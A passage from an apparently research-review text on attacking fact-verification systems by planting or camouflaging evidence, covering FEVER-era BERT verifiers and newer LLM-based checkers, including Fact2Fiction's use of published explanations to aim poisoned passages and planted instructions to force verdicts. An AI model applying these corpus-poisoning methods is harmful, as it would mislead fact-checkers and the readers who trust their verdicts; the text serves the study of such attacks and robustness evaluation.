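|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character changes that readers can't see | Camouflaging | Replace | All | Supported, Refuted |
| Paraphrase that omits the relevant detail | Camouflaging | Replace | All | Supported, Refuted |
| New text in place of the original sentence | Camouflaging | Replace | Not required | Supported, Refuted |
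| Original sentence rewritten to agree with the claim | Planting | Add or replace | Part | Refuted |
| Newly written supporting sentences | Planting | Add or replace | Not required | Refuted, NEI |

Abdelnabi and Fritz point out that deleting evidence to hide it may look suspicious and isn't always possible, so they studied subtler changes with the same effect. Claims labelled "not enough info" (NEI) have no relevant evidence to hide. Planting text against a true claim is harder than planting support for a false one, because the attacker first has to come up with a contrary claim for the text to support.

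An attacker with add access can create a page or append text to one, but can't change the original evidence. Replace access also lets the attacker overwrite that evidence. In Abdelnabi and Fritz's experiments, camouflaging worked only with replace access, because with add access alone a system could still find the original. Planting worked almost as well with add access alone. They describe this as a finding only about the attacks they tried. Future attacks might hide the real evidence without changing it, by adding text that outranks it.

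The names of attacks can be misleading. In the setting they call "adversarial modification", Du and colleagues inserted new sentences into existing articles and left the old sentences in place. The name suggests what Abdelnabi and Fritz call replace access, but the attacker needed only add access.

"Context" means how much of an evidence sentence's information an attack replaces with new and possibly incorrect information. A paraphrase that drops a crucial date keeps the full context under this definition, because it adds nothing false. Keeping the context therefore makes a change harder for a page's editors to notice, but the evidence may no longer settle the claim.

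### The attacker's models and knowledge

Attackers can prepare their changes on their own models. Some of the attacks that Abdelnabi and Fritz tested require only a retriever, to find the sentences worth changing, while others also require a verifier or a model that writes text. The attacker's verifier judged a claim against one sentence at a time, whereas the target verifier combined several.

Abdelnabi and Fritz tested attackers that had the target's own retriever, a retriever of the same design from a separate training run, or one of a different design. They also varied how much of FEVER's training data the attacker had, down to 10%. Such comparisons show whether an attack depends on inside information. An attack that fails when the attacker's retriever differs from the target's would be a smaller threat to a system whose retriever is secret.

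The attacker may not know how a user will word the claim either. Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore altered the evidence using the original wording and tested it on paraphrases. They kept only paraphrases that named the same people and things as the original and received the same verdict from the system before any attack, which left about 70% of the data. Without this restriction, the new wording rather than the altered evidence might have changed the verdict.

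A tester also has to limit the amount of altered text. Abdelnabi and Fritz edited at most five sentences per claim and repeated the tests with limits of two and one. Du and colleagues compared allowing any number of the retrieved sentences to be false with allowing only one. They also tested an extreme condition in which the system could retrieve only generated text. This condition gives a reference point for the damage that false evidence can do, but no realistic attacker could remove everything else from the corpus.

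### What to measure

The basic measure is accuracy before and after the attack, reported separately for each original verdict. An overall figure can mislead because it depends on which claims the tester included. The "total" accuracy in the FEVER tests by Du and colleagues, for example, covers only Refuted and NEI claims.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an attack affected the retriever or the verifier, so testers also measure how often the system retrieves the altered text. Liu and colleagues list two such measures. Adversarial evidence recall is the share of the altered sentences that the system retrieves, and the injection rate is the share of the retrieved evidence that is malicious. If an attacker plants two sentences and both are among the five that a system retrieves, recall is 100% and the injection rate is 40%. If the attacker plants 75 sentences and they fill all five places,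 recall is less than 7% but the injection rate is 100%. A planting attack can therefore be very effective despite low recall, and attackers who camouflage evidence usually want low recall.

Abdelnabi and Fritz also report the share of verdicts that move to NEI, which should be high for camouflaging and low for planting. They define it as the ratio of predictions that changed to NEI, but don't say which predictions make up the total. Their results suggest that the total includes only verdicts that changed or became wrong. In one camouflaging test the share was 83.6%, although the system still gave the original, definite verdict on about 45% of the claims. Those claims can't also have moved to NEI, so the 83.6% can't be a share of all verdicts.

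Liu and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of target claims on which the attack produces the intended wrong verdict. The system fail rate also counts unintended wrong verdicts, such as Not Enough Info when the attacker wanted Supported. Both rates depend on which claims the tester treats as targets.

Suppose a tester plants false support for 200 false claims, hoping to change Refuted to Supported, and records these invented results:

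| Verdict before the attack | Refuted after | Supported after | NEI after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted (right) | 80 | 64 | 16 | 160 |
| Supported | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| NEI | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

Suppose also that the system retrieved planted text for 100 of the 160 claims it had first judged correctly, and that these include all 64 reversals. The same 64 reversals then give three different success rates:

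| Claims in the denominator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All 200 claims | 32% |
| The 160 claims that the system first judged correctly | 40% |
| The 100 of those for which it retrieved planted text | 64% |

The 64% measures only the verifier, because it excludes every claim for which the system retrieved no planted text. The system retrieved planted text for 62.5% of the 160 claims, so the rate for the whole system is 62.5% × 64% = 40%. The 32% is lower because its denominator also includes 40 claims that the system had already judged wrongly.

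Using only the claims that a system first judged correctly isolates the effect of the attack but makes systems harder to compare. A weak system might have judged only the 60 easiest claims correctly, so the attack's success rate against it would describe a different set of claims. The rate also depends on which verdict changes count as successes. Including the 16 moves from Refuted to NEI raises it from 40% to 50% of the 160 claims. A tester who counted all Supported verdicts after the attack would report 96 out of 200, or 48%, including 24 errors that the system made without any attack. Publishing the full table of verdicts before and after the attack lets readers calculate any of these rates except the one that depends on retrieval.

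### Checking that the attack is valid

Planted text may do little more than repeat the claim. Retrievers match such text easily, but an attacker who didn't know the claim's exact wording would be unlikely to produce it. Du and colleagues found this copying for about 20% of the claims in their main FEVER experiment, and the systems misjudged those claims more often than the rest. Even if copying caused every error on those claims, it would account for at most about 20 points of the nearly 42-point drop in accuracy for KGAT, a FEVER system from 2020. Abdelnabi and Fritz discarded exact copies when they selected newly written evidence.

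Planted sentences might also lower accuracy by displacing useful evidence from a short list, whatever they contain. Du and colleagues tested this by replacing them with random Wikipedia sentences. KGAT's accuracy then fell by 6.63 points instead of 30.05 on Refuted claims, and by 7.73 points instead of 53.42 on NEI claims. Most of the damage therefore came from the content of the planted text. But random sentences are easy to dismiss as irrelevant, so true sentences about the same subject would have been a stricter control.

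Someone also has to read the planted text to check whether it contradicts the correct verdict. Du and colleagues used an automatic method that attacked the true claim that Bessie Smith was a singer with the counterclaim that she was a vegetarian. Evidence that she was a vegetarian doesn't refute the claim that she was a singer, so a verifier that kept its verdict would have shown no particular resistance to false evidence.

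Du and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the generated text. For each of 1,000 claims, three crowd workers looked at five pieces of retrieved evidence and marked those they thought a machine had written. The workers found only 23.6% of the generated sentences, and only 48.6% of the sentences they marked were generated. The text was evidently hard for ordinary readers to recognise, but the workers were not asked whether it was true, and a reader might take a sentence for human writing and still know that it was false.

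Researchers may have to assume that a system would retrieve their planted evidence. The FEVER systems that Du and colleagues attacked found pages by sending the names in a claim to Wikipedia's search service, which couldn't return pages that existed only in the experiment. The researchers therefore used their own rule to match generated texts to claims, assuming that a search would find a planted page with the right name in its title. Their SciFact tests didn't need this assumption, because the retrievers ranked the generated texts alongside the real abstracts.

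### Whether an attacker could control the evidence

Ou and colleagues chose to attack claims partly because they consider attacks on evidence less realistic. They argue that anyone can submit a reworded claim, whereas tampering with evidence requires control over sources, which attackers often lack when a system searches the open web.

The objection is weaker for planting, which requires only the ability to add text. An attacker who can't alter a government website or a reputable newspaper can still publish pages elsewhere. A system may not retrieve those pages, but retrieval is more likely on obscure subjects or breaking news, where there is little competing text.

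People have also altered Wikipedia. Besides the long-running bias in the Croatian edition, Du and colleagues cite employees of a medical device company who edited articles to favour treatments that used its product. Abdelnabi and Fritz cite deletions of mentions of political scandals and an edit, possibly from the same medical case, that changed the description of a procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". The deletions resemble camouflaging, and the medical edits are closer to planting.

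These cases show that people with a motive can get access and sometimes keep it for years. They don't show that automatic edits to thousands of pages would survive, and Abdelnabi and Fritz acknowledge that nobody could measure this without making real edits. The two also accept that tampering with Wikipedia would have less effect on fact-checkers who consult many sources. Camouflaging is the more doubtful threat on the open web, because an attacker would have to change every accessible copy of a fact. It is more plausible against a system that relies on one editable corpus.

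### No common protocol

Liu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the field still lacked a universal benchmark for robustness, which made it hard to compare attacks or defences. They offer their summary of results as only an approximate guide, because the studies used different settings. All but one of the evidence attacks in the summary used FEVER, so sharing a dataset hasn't been enough to make results comparable.

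Attacks can differ greatly in how much text they plant. Du and colleagues list 995,829 generated texts for FEVER, or about 75 for each Refuted and NEI claim in the development set. Abdelnabi and Fritz added two sentences per claim in their main planting tests. They put both sets of results in one table and warn readers about the difference, but describe Du and colleagues' earlier attack as adding ten paragraphs.

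Researchers don't classify the same attack consistently. Du and colleagues added generated articles to turn Refuted and NEI verdicts into Supported. Abdelnabi and Fritz class this attack as planting, but Liu and colleagues, in their survey, list its target as "disrupted retrieval", a label they also give to attacks that hide evidence. That label might lead a reader to expect verdicts to move to NEI, but most of the changed verdicts moved to Supported.

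## Rewritten and generated evidence against FEVER systems

Two studies established the practice of testing fact verification systems on altered evidence. Du and colleagues planted text written by a language model, and Abdelnabi and Fritz then compared several ways of planting false evidence and hiding true evidence. Both studies attacked systems from 2020 and 2021 that used BERT or similar models, so their results are dated. They still show which verdicts false evidence changes most easily and whether the retriever or the verifier causes the errors.

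### Generated articles in the corpus

Du and colleagues used Grover, a language model trained to write news, to produce ten articles for each Refuted or NEI claim in FEVER's development set. They split the articles into paragraphs to match the corpus, which contains only the openings of Wikipedia pages. The new texts made up about 16% of the enlarged corpus.

One false claim was that Starrcade was an annual wrestling event that began in 1988. Wikipedia calls the 1988 event the sixth annual Starrcade. A generated text described Starrcade as a monthly event held between 1988 and 2003, which matches the claim's starting year but contradicts its frequency. The planted evidence was often imperfect in this way.

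The three systems tested were CorefBERT, KGAT and MLA, all near the top of FEVER's leaderboard. The table gives their label accuracy in percent:

| Evidence available | CorefBERT, Refuted | CorefBERT, NEI | KGAT, Refuted | KGAT, NEI | MLA, Refuted | MLA, NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia | 74.03 | 72.07 | 72.50 | 69.01 | 78.71 | 73.13 |
| Articles added, only one generated sentence retrieved | 47.22 | 22.38 | 48.63 | 19.52 | 73.04 | 48.81 |
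| Articles added, no limit | 39.63 | 17.54 | 42.45 | 15.59 | 71.84 | 31.87 |
| Generated articles only | 27.09 | 15.26 | 31.47 | 15.38 | 29.76 | 28.33 |

NEI claims were easier to attack than Refuted ones. The retrievers returned about the same proportion of generated text for both, so the difference probably arose in the verifiers. Wikipedia usually has a sentence that contradicts a Refuted claim, but nothing to counter planted support for an NEI claim. For KGAT, keeping the real Wikipedia in the corpus barely helped on NEI claims (15.59% against 15.38% without it). However, Supported may be a reasonable verdict on an NEI claim once the corpus contains support for it, so the losses on Refuted claims are clearer failures.

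A single generated sentence lowered KGAT's score by 24 points on Refuted claims and 49 on NEI claims, compared with 30 and 53 when the number of generated sentences was unlimited. A random Wikipedia sentence in its place lowered the score by only 1.86 and 7.01 points. Du and colleagues also let the verifier read ten sentences instead of five, but the effect of one false sentence hardly changed.

For comparison, Du and colleagues replaced the generated articles with a collection of 74 million news documents that shared keywords with the claims. KGAT's overall accuracy fell from 70.76% to 67.10% with the news documents and to 29.02% with the generated articles. They conclude that generated disinformation deceives these systems more effectively than false content written by people. But they chose the news by subject and didn't check whether it was false. One retrieved sentence, for example,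 described how the wrestler Goldberg lost his winning streak at Starrcade in 1998, which doesn't show whether the event was annual or when it began.

The news test is a stricter control than random sentences because many of the news documents were about the right subject. Accuracy fell less with news than with generated articles, even when all the retrieved sentences came from the news. This suggests that planted text lowers accuracy mainly by appearing to support the claim.

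### Sentences inserted into existing pages

In a second set of tests, Du and colleagues added sentences to relevant Wikipedia articles. Some were paraphrases of the claim. Others were copies with important words changed, so that they resembled the claim without supporting it. For the claim that Damon Albarn's debut album came out in 2011, one paraphrase was "Albarn's first album was released in 2011", and one altered copy was "Matt Coldplay's debut album was released in 202". As an extreme case, the researchers inserted the claim itself.

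| Sentence inserted | CorefBERT, Refuted | CorefBERT, NEI | KGAT, Refuted | KGAT, NEI | MLA, Refuted | MLA, NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.03 | 72.07 | 72.50 | 69.01 | 78.71 | 73.13 |
| Claim with important words changed | 66.50 | 41.15 | 68.90 | 16.74 | 81.83 | 40.02 |
| Paraphrase of the claim | 36.66 | 28.58 | 51.74 | 22.70 | 70.57 | 34.86 |
| The claim itself | 7.94 | 1.61 | 23.78 | 0.02 | 45.96 | 4.37 |

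Paraphrases of the claim harmed FEVER systems about as much as whole generated articles did. Abdelnabi and Fritz left paraphrases out of their comparison because they considered such short restatements unrealistic.

The altered copies do not change the correct verdict, whether the tester judges by the facts or by the text, because a sentence about Matt Coldplay is not evidence about Damon Albarn. Yet they lowered KGAT's accuracy on NEI claims by 52 points, more than the paraphrases did. KGAT apparently made a more basic mistake here, responding to similar wording without checking who the sentence was about. On Refuted claims, the altered copies did little harm and slightly raised MLA's accuracy. A changed date or name can look like a contradiction, which would push a verifier towards the correct answer.

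When Wikipedia contained the claim itself, KGAT correctly answered NEI on only about one of the 6,666 NEI claims. All three systems did better on Refuted claims, both in this test and when only generated articles were available. Du and colleagues suggest that the underlying language models already encoded some information about which claims were false. That may be part of the reason, but the sentence refuting each claim was still in the corpus when the claim was inserted, and it may also have helped. That sentence was not available in the test with only generated articles, where MLA's advantage on Refuted claims was less than two points.

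### The retriever's part in resistance

MLA lost only seven points on Refuted claims when Du and colleagues added the articles, compared with 30 for KGAT. To find out why, Du and colleagues exchanged the two systems' sentence retrievers and repeated the test:

| Verifier | Sentence retriever | Accuracy on Refuted claims | Accuracy on NEI claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT | KGAT | 42.45% | 15.59% |
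| KGAT | MLA | 49.89% | 18.18% |
| MLA | MLA | 71.84% | 31.87% |
| MLA | KGAT | 23.42% | 30.24% |

Generated text made up 50.1% of the sentences that MLA's retriever returned and 62.5% of those that KGAT's returned. KGAT's verifier did better with MLA's retriever than with its own, while MLA's verifier did far worse on Refuted claims with KGAT's retriever. Much of MLA's resistance on those claims therefore seems to depend on its retriever. On NEI claims, MLA's verifier did better than KGAT's with either retriever.

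Du and colleagues suspect that a verifier adapts to the kind of evidence its own retriever returns during training. If so, a mismatched retriever could lower accuracy even without false evidence. Testing the mixed pairs on the original Wikipedia would show how much of the fall to 23.42% came from the attack.

### Scientific and COVID-19 claims

The other two datasets in the study are much smaller. For the 300 development claims in SciFact, Du and colleagues added 21,963 generated texts to a corpus of 5,183 scientific abstracts, so false texts outnumbered real ones by more than four to one. The table gives the systems' scores for labelling abstracts:

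| System | Original abstracts | With generated texts |
|---|---|---|
| VeriSci | 51.03 | 25.57 |
| SciKGAT | 58.04 | 37.46 |
| ParagraphJoint | 55.52 | 41.31 |

Some of the generated text made little sense. One passage about diabetes in India mentioned a "cone-by-one" survey question and a figure of −9,145 trillion. Grover had little training on scientific writing, but the retrievers still selected its output. SciFact's scores depend on finding the right abstracts as well as labelling them, so a generated text can lower the score just by taking a real abstract's place in the retrieved results. The large drops therefore don't show that the verifiers based their labels on the false text.

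CovidFact contains claims about COVID-19 collected from a discussion forum. Its refuted claims are automatically altered versions of the originals. Adding 2,709 generated texts to 1,003 search results reduced accuracy on 271 of these refuted claims from 83.8% to 69.4%. Du and colleagues compare the lower figure with the 67.6% that a system would get by always choosing the dataset's most common label. The 14-point drop is informative, but 67.6% is the wrong baseline for this test, because all the claims were refuted and a system that always answered "refuted" would have scored 100%.

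### Hiding true evidence

Abdelnabi and Fritz also attacked KGAT on FEVER. Before any attack, their version was 89.0% accurate on Supported claims, 71.2% on Refuted claims and 72.4% on NEI claims. Their camouflaging attacks used several methods to change up to five evidence sentences per claim.

The crudest methods replaced words in the evidence. One turned a statement that Ann Richards was the second female governor of Texas into a sentence about the "second daughters governors du Texas". Another chose words that suited the sentence better but could introduce errors, such as changing a single parliament for England and Scotland into a single legislature for Britain and Ireland.

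A third method made character changes that are invisible to a reader but prevent a language model from recognising the words. A fourth paraphrased the evidence and left out the detail needed to check the claim. For the false claim that the music producer Murda Beatz is really called Marshall Mathers, the paraphrase omitted his real name, Shane Lee Lindstrom. The last method replaced the evidence with new text on a similar subject, and this text didn't have to be true.

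| Change to the evidence | Supported | Refuted | Altered sentences retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 71.2% | – |
| Word replacement without regard to context | 68.9% | 65.4% | 42.1% |
| Word replacement suited to the context | 50.7% | 59.7% | 30.3% |
| Look-alike characters, aimed at the verifier, up to 5 changes | 39.6% | 50.3% | 55.2% |
| Look-alike characters, aimed at the retriever, up to 5 changes | 62.3% | 60.5% | 31.5% |
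| Look-alike characters, aimed at the retriever, up to 12 changes | 25.9% | 42.6% | 16.5% |
| Paraphrase omitting the detail | 51.0% | 54.3% | 54.4% |
| New text omitting the detail | 29.9% | 46.8% | 30.9% |

Between 69% and 90% of the changed verdicts became NEI, depending on the method. This is expected when evidence becomes unreadable or no longer settles the claim.

With a limit of five character changes, the attack that targeted the verifier did more damage than the one that targeted the retriever, although the system still retrieved more than half of the altered sentences. The retriever attack chose words that the evidence shared with the claim, including unimportant ones such as "is". With a limit of 12 changes, the retriever attack hid most of the altered sentences and did the most damage of any camouflaging attack in the table.

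Supported verdicts were much easier to change than Refuted ones. Under the last method in the table, KGAT's accuracy fell to about a third of its original level on Supported claims and two-thirds on Refuted ones. Abdelnabi and Fritz don't explain this difference. KGAT may have learned to associate negative phrasing with Refuted, as other FEVER-trained models do, and so needed less evidence to reach that verdict.

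The 51.0% accuracy on Supported claims after paraphrasing isn't necessarily a sign of robustness, because it includes both verdicts that the evidence still supported and verdicts that it no longer did. In some cases the decisive detail survived because every available paraphrase contained it. If a paraphrase removed the only decisive detail, a verifier that still answered Supported gave an unjustified verdict, which is the error that Atanasova and colleagues measured on incomplete evidence.

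Camouflaging worked only when the altered sentence replaced the original. When both were in the corpus, accuracy on Supported claims stayed above 88% for all three methods that Abdelnabi and Fritz tested this way. When the original was replaced, character changes to one sentence reduced average accuracy on Supported and Refuted claims from 80.1% to 53.7%, and changes to up to five sentences reduced it to 45.0%. Most FEVER claims depend on only one sentence, so a corpus that repeats its facts more often would probably be harder to attack by altering one sentence.

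### Planting support for wrong claims

The planting attacks added text that agreed with a wrong claim. One method, claim-aligned rewriting, changed the parts of the true evidence that contradicted the claim. For example, it turned evidence that Telemundo is an American Spanish-language network into a sentence calling it an English-language network, but left the information about its owner almost unchanged. The other method generated new supporting sentences from the claim alone. For the NEI claim that Tilda Swinton is a vegan, it produced a sentence about her recognition for her "work as a vegan and as a journalist".

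Abdelnabi and Fritz tested both methods with and without filtering, in which the attacker writes several versions and keeps those that its own verifier rates as most supportive. In these tests, the original evidence stayed in the corpus:

| Planted text | Refuted | NEI | Planted sentences retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 72.4% | – |
| Rewritten evidence | 51.2% | – | 95.2% |
| Rewritten evidence, filtered | 38.4% | – | 94.4% |
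| New supporting sentences | 61.2% | 60.5% | 70.1% |
| New supporting sentences, filtered | 42.0% | 32.2% | 85.7% |

Only 2% to 11% of the changed verdicts moved to NEI, depending on the method. Rewritten sentences were easier to retrieve than new ones, probably because they began as relevant evidence. Filtering mattered more for the new sentences, which often failed to support the claim. The generator had particular trouble with negative claims. Given the false claim that the actress Janet Leigh was incapable of writing, it wrote that she "became a teacher and writer".

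Replacing the true evidence reduced accuracy only slightly more than adding to it. The unfiltered rewriting attack reduced accuracy on Refuted claims to 51.2% when it added to the true evidence and to 49.2% when it replaced that evidence. Adding one filtered sentence instead of two still reduced accuracy on these claims to 44%.

The researchers plausibly suggest that true evidence gave so little protection because of how the verifiers were trained. FEVER-trained verifiers had learned from claims with few relevant sentences and had no training on contradictory evidence, so they may have looked for any sentence that agreed with the claim without weighing it against the rest. This works well on ordinary FEVER data, where one supporting sentence is usually enough. Verifiers built on large language models might weigh conflicting evidence better, although *ADMIT* (2025) still described their robustness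 to planted text as underexplored.

### Two sentences against ten articles

Abdelnabi and Fritz use KGAT's accuracy to compare their planting attacks with the generated articles from the earlier study. They report that rewriting is more effective on Refuted claims (38.4% accuracy, against 42.4% with the articles) and that the articles are more effective on NEI claims (15.5%, against 32.2% with new supporting sentences). The comparison has several problems.

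The newer attacks use two sentences per claim, against about 75 texts from Du and colleagues. The similar effect of the newer attacks on Refuted claims is therefore more impressive than the paper's figure of ten paragraphs suggests.

The two studies also mean different things by "one false sentence". Abdelnabi and Fritz added one sentence to the corpus. Du and colleagues let the system retrieve only one generated sentence, but apparently from the full set of articles, so the retriever could have picked the one that best matched the claim. Du and colleagues' 19.52% on NEI claims therefore doesn't show the effect of adding one sentence, although Abdelnabi and Fritz present it that way.

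The comparison favours the articles, because Grover copied roughly 20% of the claims, while the newer attacks excluded exact copies. If KGAT got all the copied claims wrong, and copying was equally common for both labels, its accuracy on the other 80% would be 42.45 ÷ 0.8, or about 53%, on Refuted claims and about 19% on NEI claims. Under this extreme assumption, the articles would be much weaker than rewriting on Refuted claims but still stronger than the new sentences on NEI claims. Even if all the copies were for NEI claims, accuracy on the remaining NEI claims would be at most 26%, below the 32.2% under the newer attack.

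Filtering helped the newer attacks, but it required a verifier trained on FEVER, which Du and colleagues' attack did not need. Without filtering, new supporting sentences reduced accuracy by only 10 points on Refuted claims and 12 on NEI claims. With filtering, two sentences can reduce accuracy on Refuted claims roughly as much as dozens of unfiltered paragraphs.

The two versions of KGAT also started from slightly different accuracies. The best rewriting attack lowered accuracy on Refuted claims by 32.8 points and the articles lowered it by 30.1, a smaller difference than the one between the final accuracies.

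### How much the attacker had to know

The main results assume that the attacker has the target's own retriever. Abdelnabi and Fritz repeated some of the camouflaging attacks with a separately trained copy, and accuracy changed by about one point at most. With a retriever based on ESIM, an older inference model, average accuracy after the character attack was 47%, compared with 45% with the target's retriever. Planting text was still effective when the attacker rewrote and filtered the evidence using only a retriever, which lowered accuracy on Refuted claims to 43.7%, compared with 38.4% with a verifier.

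These limits on the attacker's knowledge are mild. The separate copy had the same design and training data as the target's retriever, and the attacker always trained on at least some of FEVER. Giving the attacker only 10% of that data changed most results by no more than about 3.5 points. Attacks on a private system with different training data could be less successful, but the study doesn't test them.

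The attack that wrote new supporting sentences was more effective when its generator was trained on less data. Average accuracy on Refuted and NEI claims fell from 37.1% when the generator was trained on all the data to 25.1% when it was trained on a tenth. The less-trained generator wrote simpler sentences that stated the claim more directly. Abdelnabi and Fritz measured the distance in meaning between the evidence and the claim, which averaged 0.87 for real evidence, 0.79 for the fully trained generator, 0.75 for the less-trained one and 0.57 for the generated articles. By this measure, the less-trained generator's more damaging sentences were less like real FEVER evidence than the fully trained generator's, but more like it than the articles were.

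The same attacks, unchanged, also worked on three other verifiers. After the character changes, accuracy on Supported claims was 65.1% for CorefRoBERTa-large and 39.9% for CorefBERT-base, probably because the two models tokenize text differently. The effects of omissions and planted sentences varied less between verifiers. Filtered rewriting reduced accuracy on Refuted claims to between 36.9% and 44.9% across the three verifiers.

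Paraphrasing the claims afterwards did little to protect accuracy. On Refuted claims after filtered rewriting, accuracy was 40.5% with the original wording and 39.1% with paraphrases. The largest gain was on Supported claims whose evidence omitted a detail, where paraphrasing raised accuracy from 54.9% to 61.6%.

### The difficulty of overturning true claims

Planting was much less effective against Supported claims. When Du and colleagues planted articles based on automatically generated counterclaims, KGAT's accuracy rose from 86.2% to 87.5%. When they wrote the counterclaims by hand for 100 claims, accuracy rose from 92% to 93%, a difference of one claim.

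Poor counterclaims explain only part of this failure. One automatically generated counterclaim only changed "Harry Potter" to "Harry bee". The handwritten ones contradicted the original claims, but Grover didn't always follow them. When given the counterclaim that the singer Bessie Smith could not sing, it wrote about a kindergarten teacher of that name who was due to perform at a football game.

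Abdelnabi and Fritz tried again with handwritten counterclaims for 150 Supported claims. They managed to lower accuracy by planting more sentences, but with limited success. In a further test, they removed the gold evidence before adding the false text:

| Evidence | Accuracy on Supported claims | Share of changed verdicts that moved to NEI |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.3% | – |
| Gold evidence removed | 42.0% | 86.4% |
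| Gold evidence removed, false text planted | 52.6% | 38.4% |

Planting false text increased the system's accuracy because some of the text supported the original claim. For example, the counterclaim that Jack Falahee is a singer led to a sentence calling him an actor and singer, which supports the original claim that he acts. But the planted text also increased Refuted verdicts, from about 8% of the claims to about 29% if the last column is a share of all wrong verdicts, as the other results suggest.

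In other cases, the planted sentences clearly contradicted a true claim and the system retrieved them, but KGAT kept its verdict. When three false sentences called the television series *House* a sitcom and one true sentence called it a medical drama, the probability that KGAT gave to Supported fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. With four sentences calling Tim Roth American, it fell from 0.96 to 0.57, which was still enough for the correct verdict.

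Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that KGAT kept its correct verdicts because of the same one-sided search for agreement, rather than because it resists false evidence. KGAT could find one sentence that supported the claim, so it gave little weight to the others. The same bias would make it accept a false claim with one planted supporting sentence. Parametric knowledge could also have helped KGAT with well-known subjects. Repeating the test with invented people and programmes would help separate the two explanations.

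### What a person reading the evidence would see

A fact-checking system can show its evidence so that a person can check the verdict, but whether this helps depends on the attack. Abdelnabi and Fritz give the example of the false claim that Yoo Jae Suk hosts the Korean programme *Weekly Idol*. In the original evidence, the hosts are the comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and the rapper Defconn.

If the attacker plants a sentence that instead names Yoo Jae Suk and Kim Jong Un as the hosts, the system returns Supported. A reader who checks only whether the displayed evidence matches the verdict will find nothing wrong, though one who recognises the second name may well be suspicious. If the attacker instead changes the evidence to say that the hosts are a comedian and a rapper, the system returns Not Enough Info (NEI). This sentence is true and consistent with the verdict, and the reader can't tell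 that the names were removed.

Invisible character changes are different because a person can still read the original words. If the system displays the altered sentence, the reader may notice that it settles a claim marked NEI. The reader loses this chance when the attack also prevents the system from retrieving the sentence. KGAT retrieved 55.2% of the altered sentences when the attack targeted the verifier, but only 16.5% when a stronger version targeted the retriever.

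Neither study measured whether the false evidence changed people's beliefs about the claims. Abdelnabi and Fritz largely judged fluency and plausibility themselves and left a user study to later work. They note that such a study would have to account for what participants already knew and avoid misleading them unethically.

Du and colleagues asked crowd workers only to identify machine-written sentences. Of the sentences the workers marked, 48.6% were generated, which may be worse than guessing. If 62.5% of the sentences they saw were generated, as in KGAT's retrieved evidence, marking sentences at random would have been right about 62.5% of the time. The workers may have found some of Wikipedia's sentences more artificial than Grover's. Du and colleagues expect trained workers to do better, but they didn't test any.

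Label accuracy also does not measure harm to readers when the verdict stays correct. MLA still labelled 71.84% of the Refuted claims correctly after the article attack, but half of the sentences it retrieved across the test were generated. A user could receive the right verdict along with several false statements presented as evidence.

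## False evidence against systems built on large language models

The FEVER systems described so far searched once for evidence on a claim, chose a few sentences and classified them. Many newer systems use a language model to split the claim into questions, search for evidence on each, and write an explanation of the verdict. Planted text still misleads these systems. Splitting the claim weakens attacks aimed at the claim as a whole, but an attacker who anticipates the questions can overcome this.

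### Planting answers to the system's questions

In *Fact2Fiction*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) planted false text to mislead two such systems, InFact and DEFAME. InFact, the TUDA_MAI team's entry, won the 2024 AVeriTeC competition. It turns a claim into a list of questions, searches for an answer to each, and combines the answers into a verdict. DEFAME, which Ou and colleagues attacked with reworded claims, plans each search based on what it has already found instead of following a fixed list.

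One claim was that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker might plant statements from supposed friends who confirm the letter, and a system that searches for the whole claim would probably find them. A system that also searches for where the story first appeared can find that it came from the satirical website Scoopertino. The planted statements don't address the story's origin, so they are less likely to affect the answer.

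He and colleagues started with the 500 development claims in AVeriTeC and kept only those that each system had correctly labelled supported or refuted before the attack (269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact). The attacker could add texts to the evidence and had black-box access to the system, which allowed them to submit a claim in advance and read the verdict and explanation. Each claim came with an average of 823 genuine texts. The main tests added roughly 8 to 66 short passages, or 1% to 8% of that number. The systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, which also wrote the planted text.

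The table gives the percentage of verdicts that each attack flipped between supported and refuted. The last two columns are for a simple system that searches for the whole claim.

| Planted text | DEFAME, 1% | DEFAME, 8% | InFact, 1% | InFact, 8% | Simple, 1% | Simple, 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim itself, or a denial of it | 17.8 | 18.2 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 24.2 | 26.8 |
| Instructions to give a certain verdict | 19.3 | 21.2 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
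| Generated false evidence | 24.5 | 42.4 | 31.8 | 43.4 | 25.7 | 56.6 |
| PoisonedRAG | 33.5 | 42.4 | 35.8 | 45.3 | 42.4 | 57.4 |
| Fact2Fiction | 42.4 | 63.6 | 46.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 | 65.7 |

PoisonedRAG, an attack designed for general question answering, ties its generated text to the wording of the whole claim. At the 8% level, it reversed 57.4% of the simple system's verdicts but only 42% to 45% of those from DEFAME and InFact, which split claims. Fact2Fiction instead plants text for each question the system is likely to generate. At the 1% level, it was about as successful against those two systems as against the simple one, so splitting the claim no longer gave clear protection.

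As with the FEVER systems, false evidence changed many verdicts even when it was a minority of the evidence retrieved. At the 1% level, planted passages made up 25.4% of what InFact retrieved and 64.8% of what DEFAME retrieved, yet InFact reversed slightly more of its verdicts.

Some verdicts might have changed without an attack. A language model's answers vary between runs, and He and colleagues kept only claims that a system had already got right. They give no results for a second run on clean evidence. But planting the bare claim or a denial reversed only 14.6% of InFact's verdicts at the 1% level, so this variation can't explain most of the 46.0%. The paper also combines attacks on true and false claims in one rate, so it doesn't show whether true claims are still harder to overturn, as they were on FEVER.

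### How published explanations help an attacker

Fact-checking systems publish explanations so that readers can judge the verdict, but the explanations also show an attacker which facts the verdict depends on. In one example, a system rejected the claim that a New Zealand food bill banned gardening because the bill didn't restrict personal gardening. Fact2Fiction aimed its false evidence at that reason. It also used the explanations to decide which questions should receive the most false evidence.

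Knowing where to concentrate the planted text helped more when the attacker could plant little of it. At the 1% level, spreading the text evenly over the questions lowered the success rate from 42.4% to 34.6% on DEFAME and from 46.0% to 33.6% on InFact. Those rates are close to PoisonedRAG's, so nearly all of Fact2Fiction's advantage at that level came from using the system's explanations to decide where to concentrate the text. Not tailoring the false answers to those explanations lowered the success rate by only two or three percentage points.

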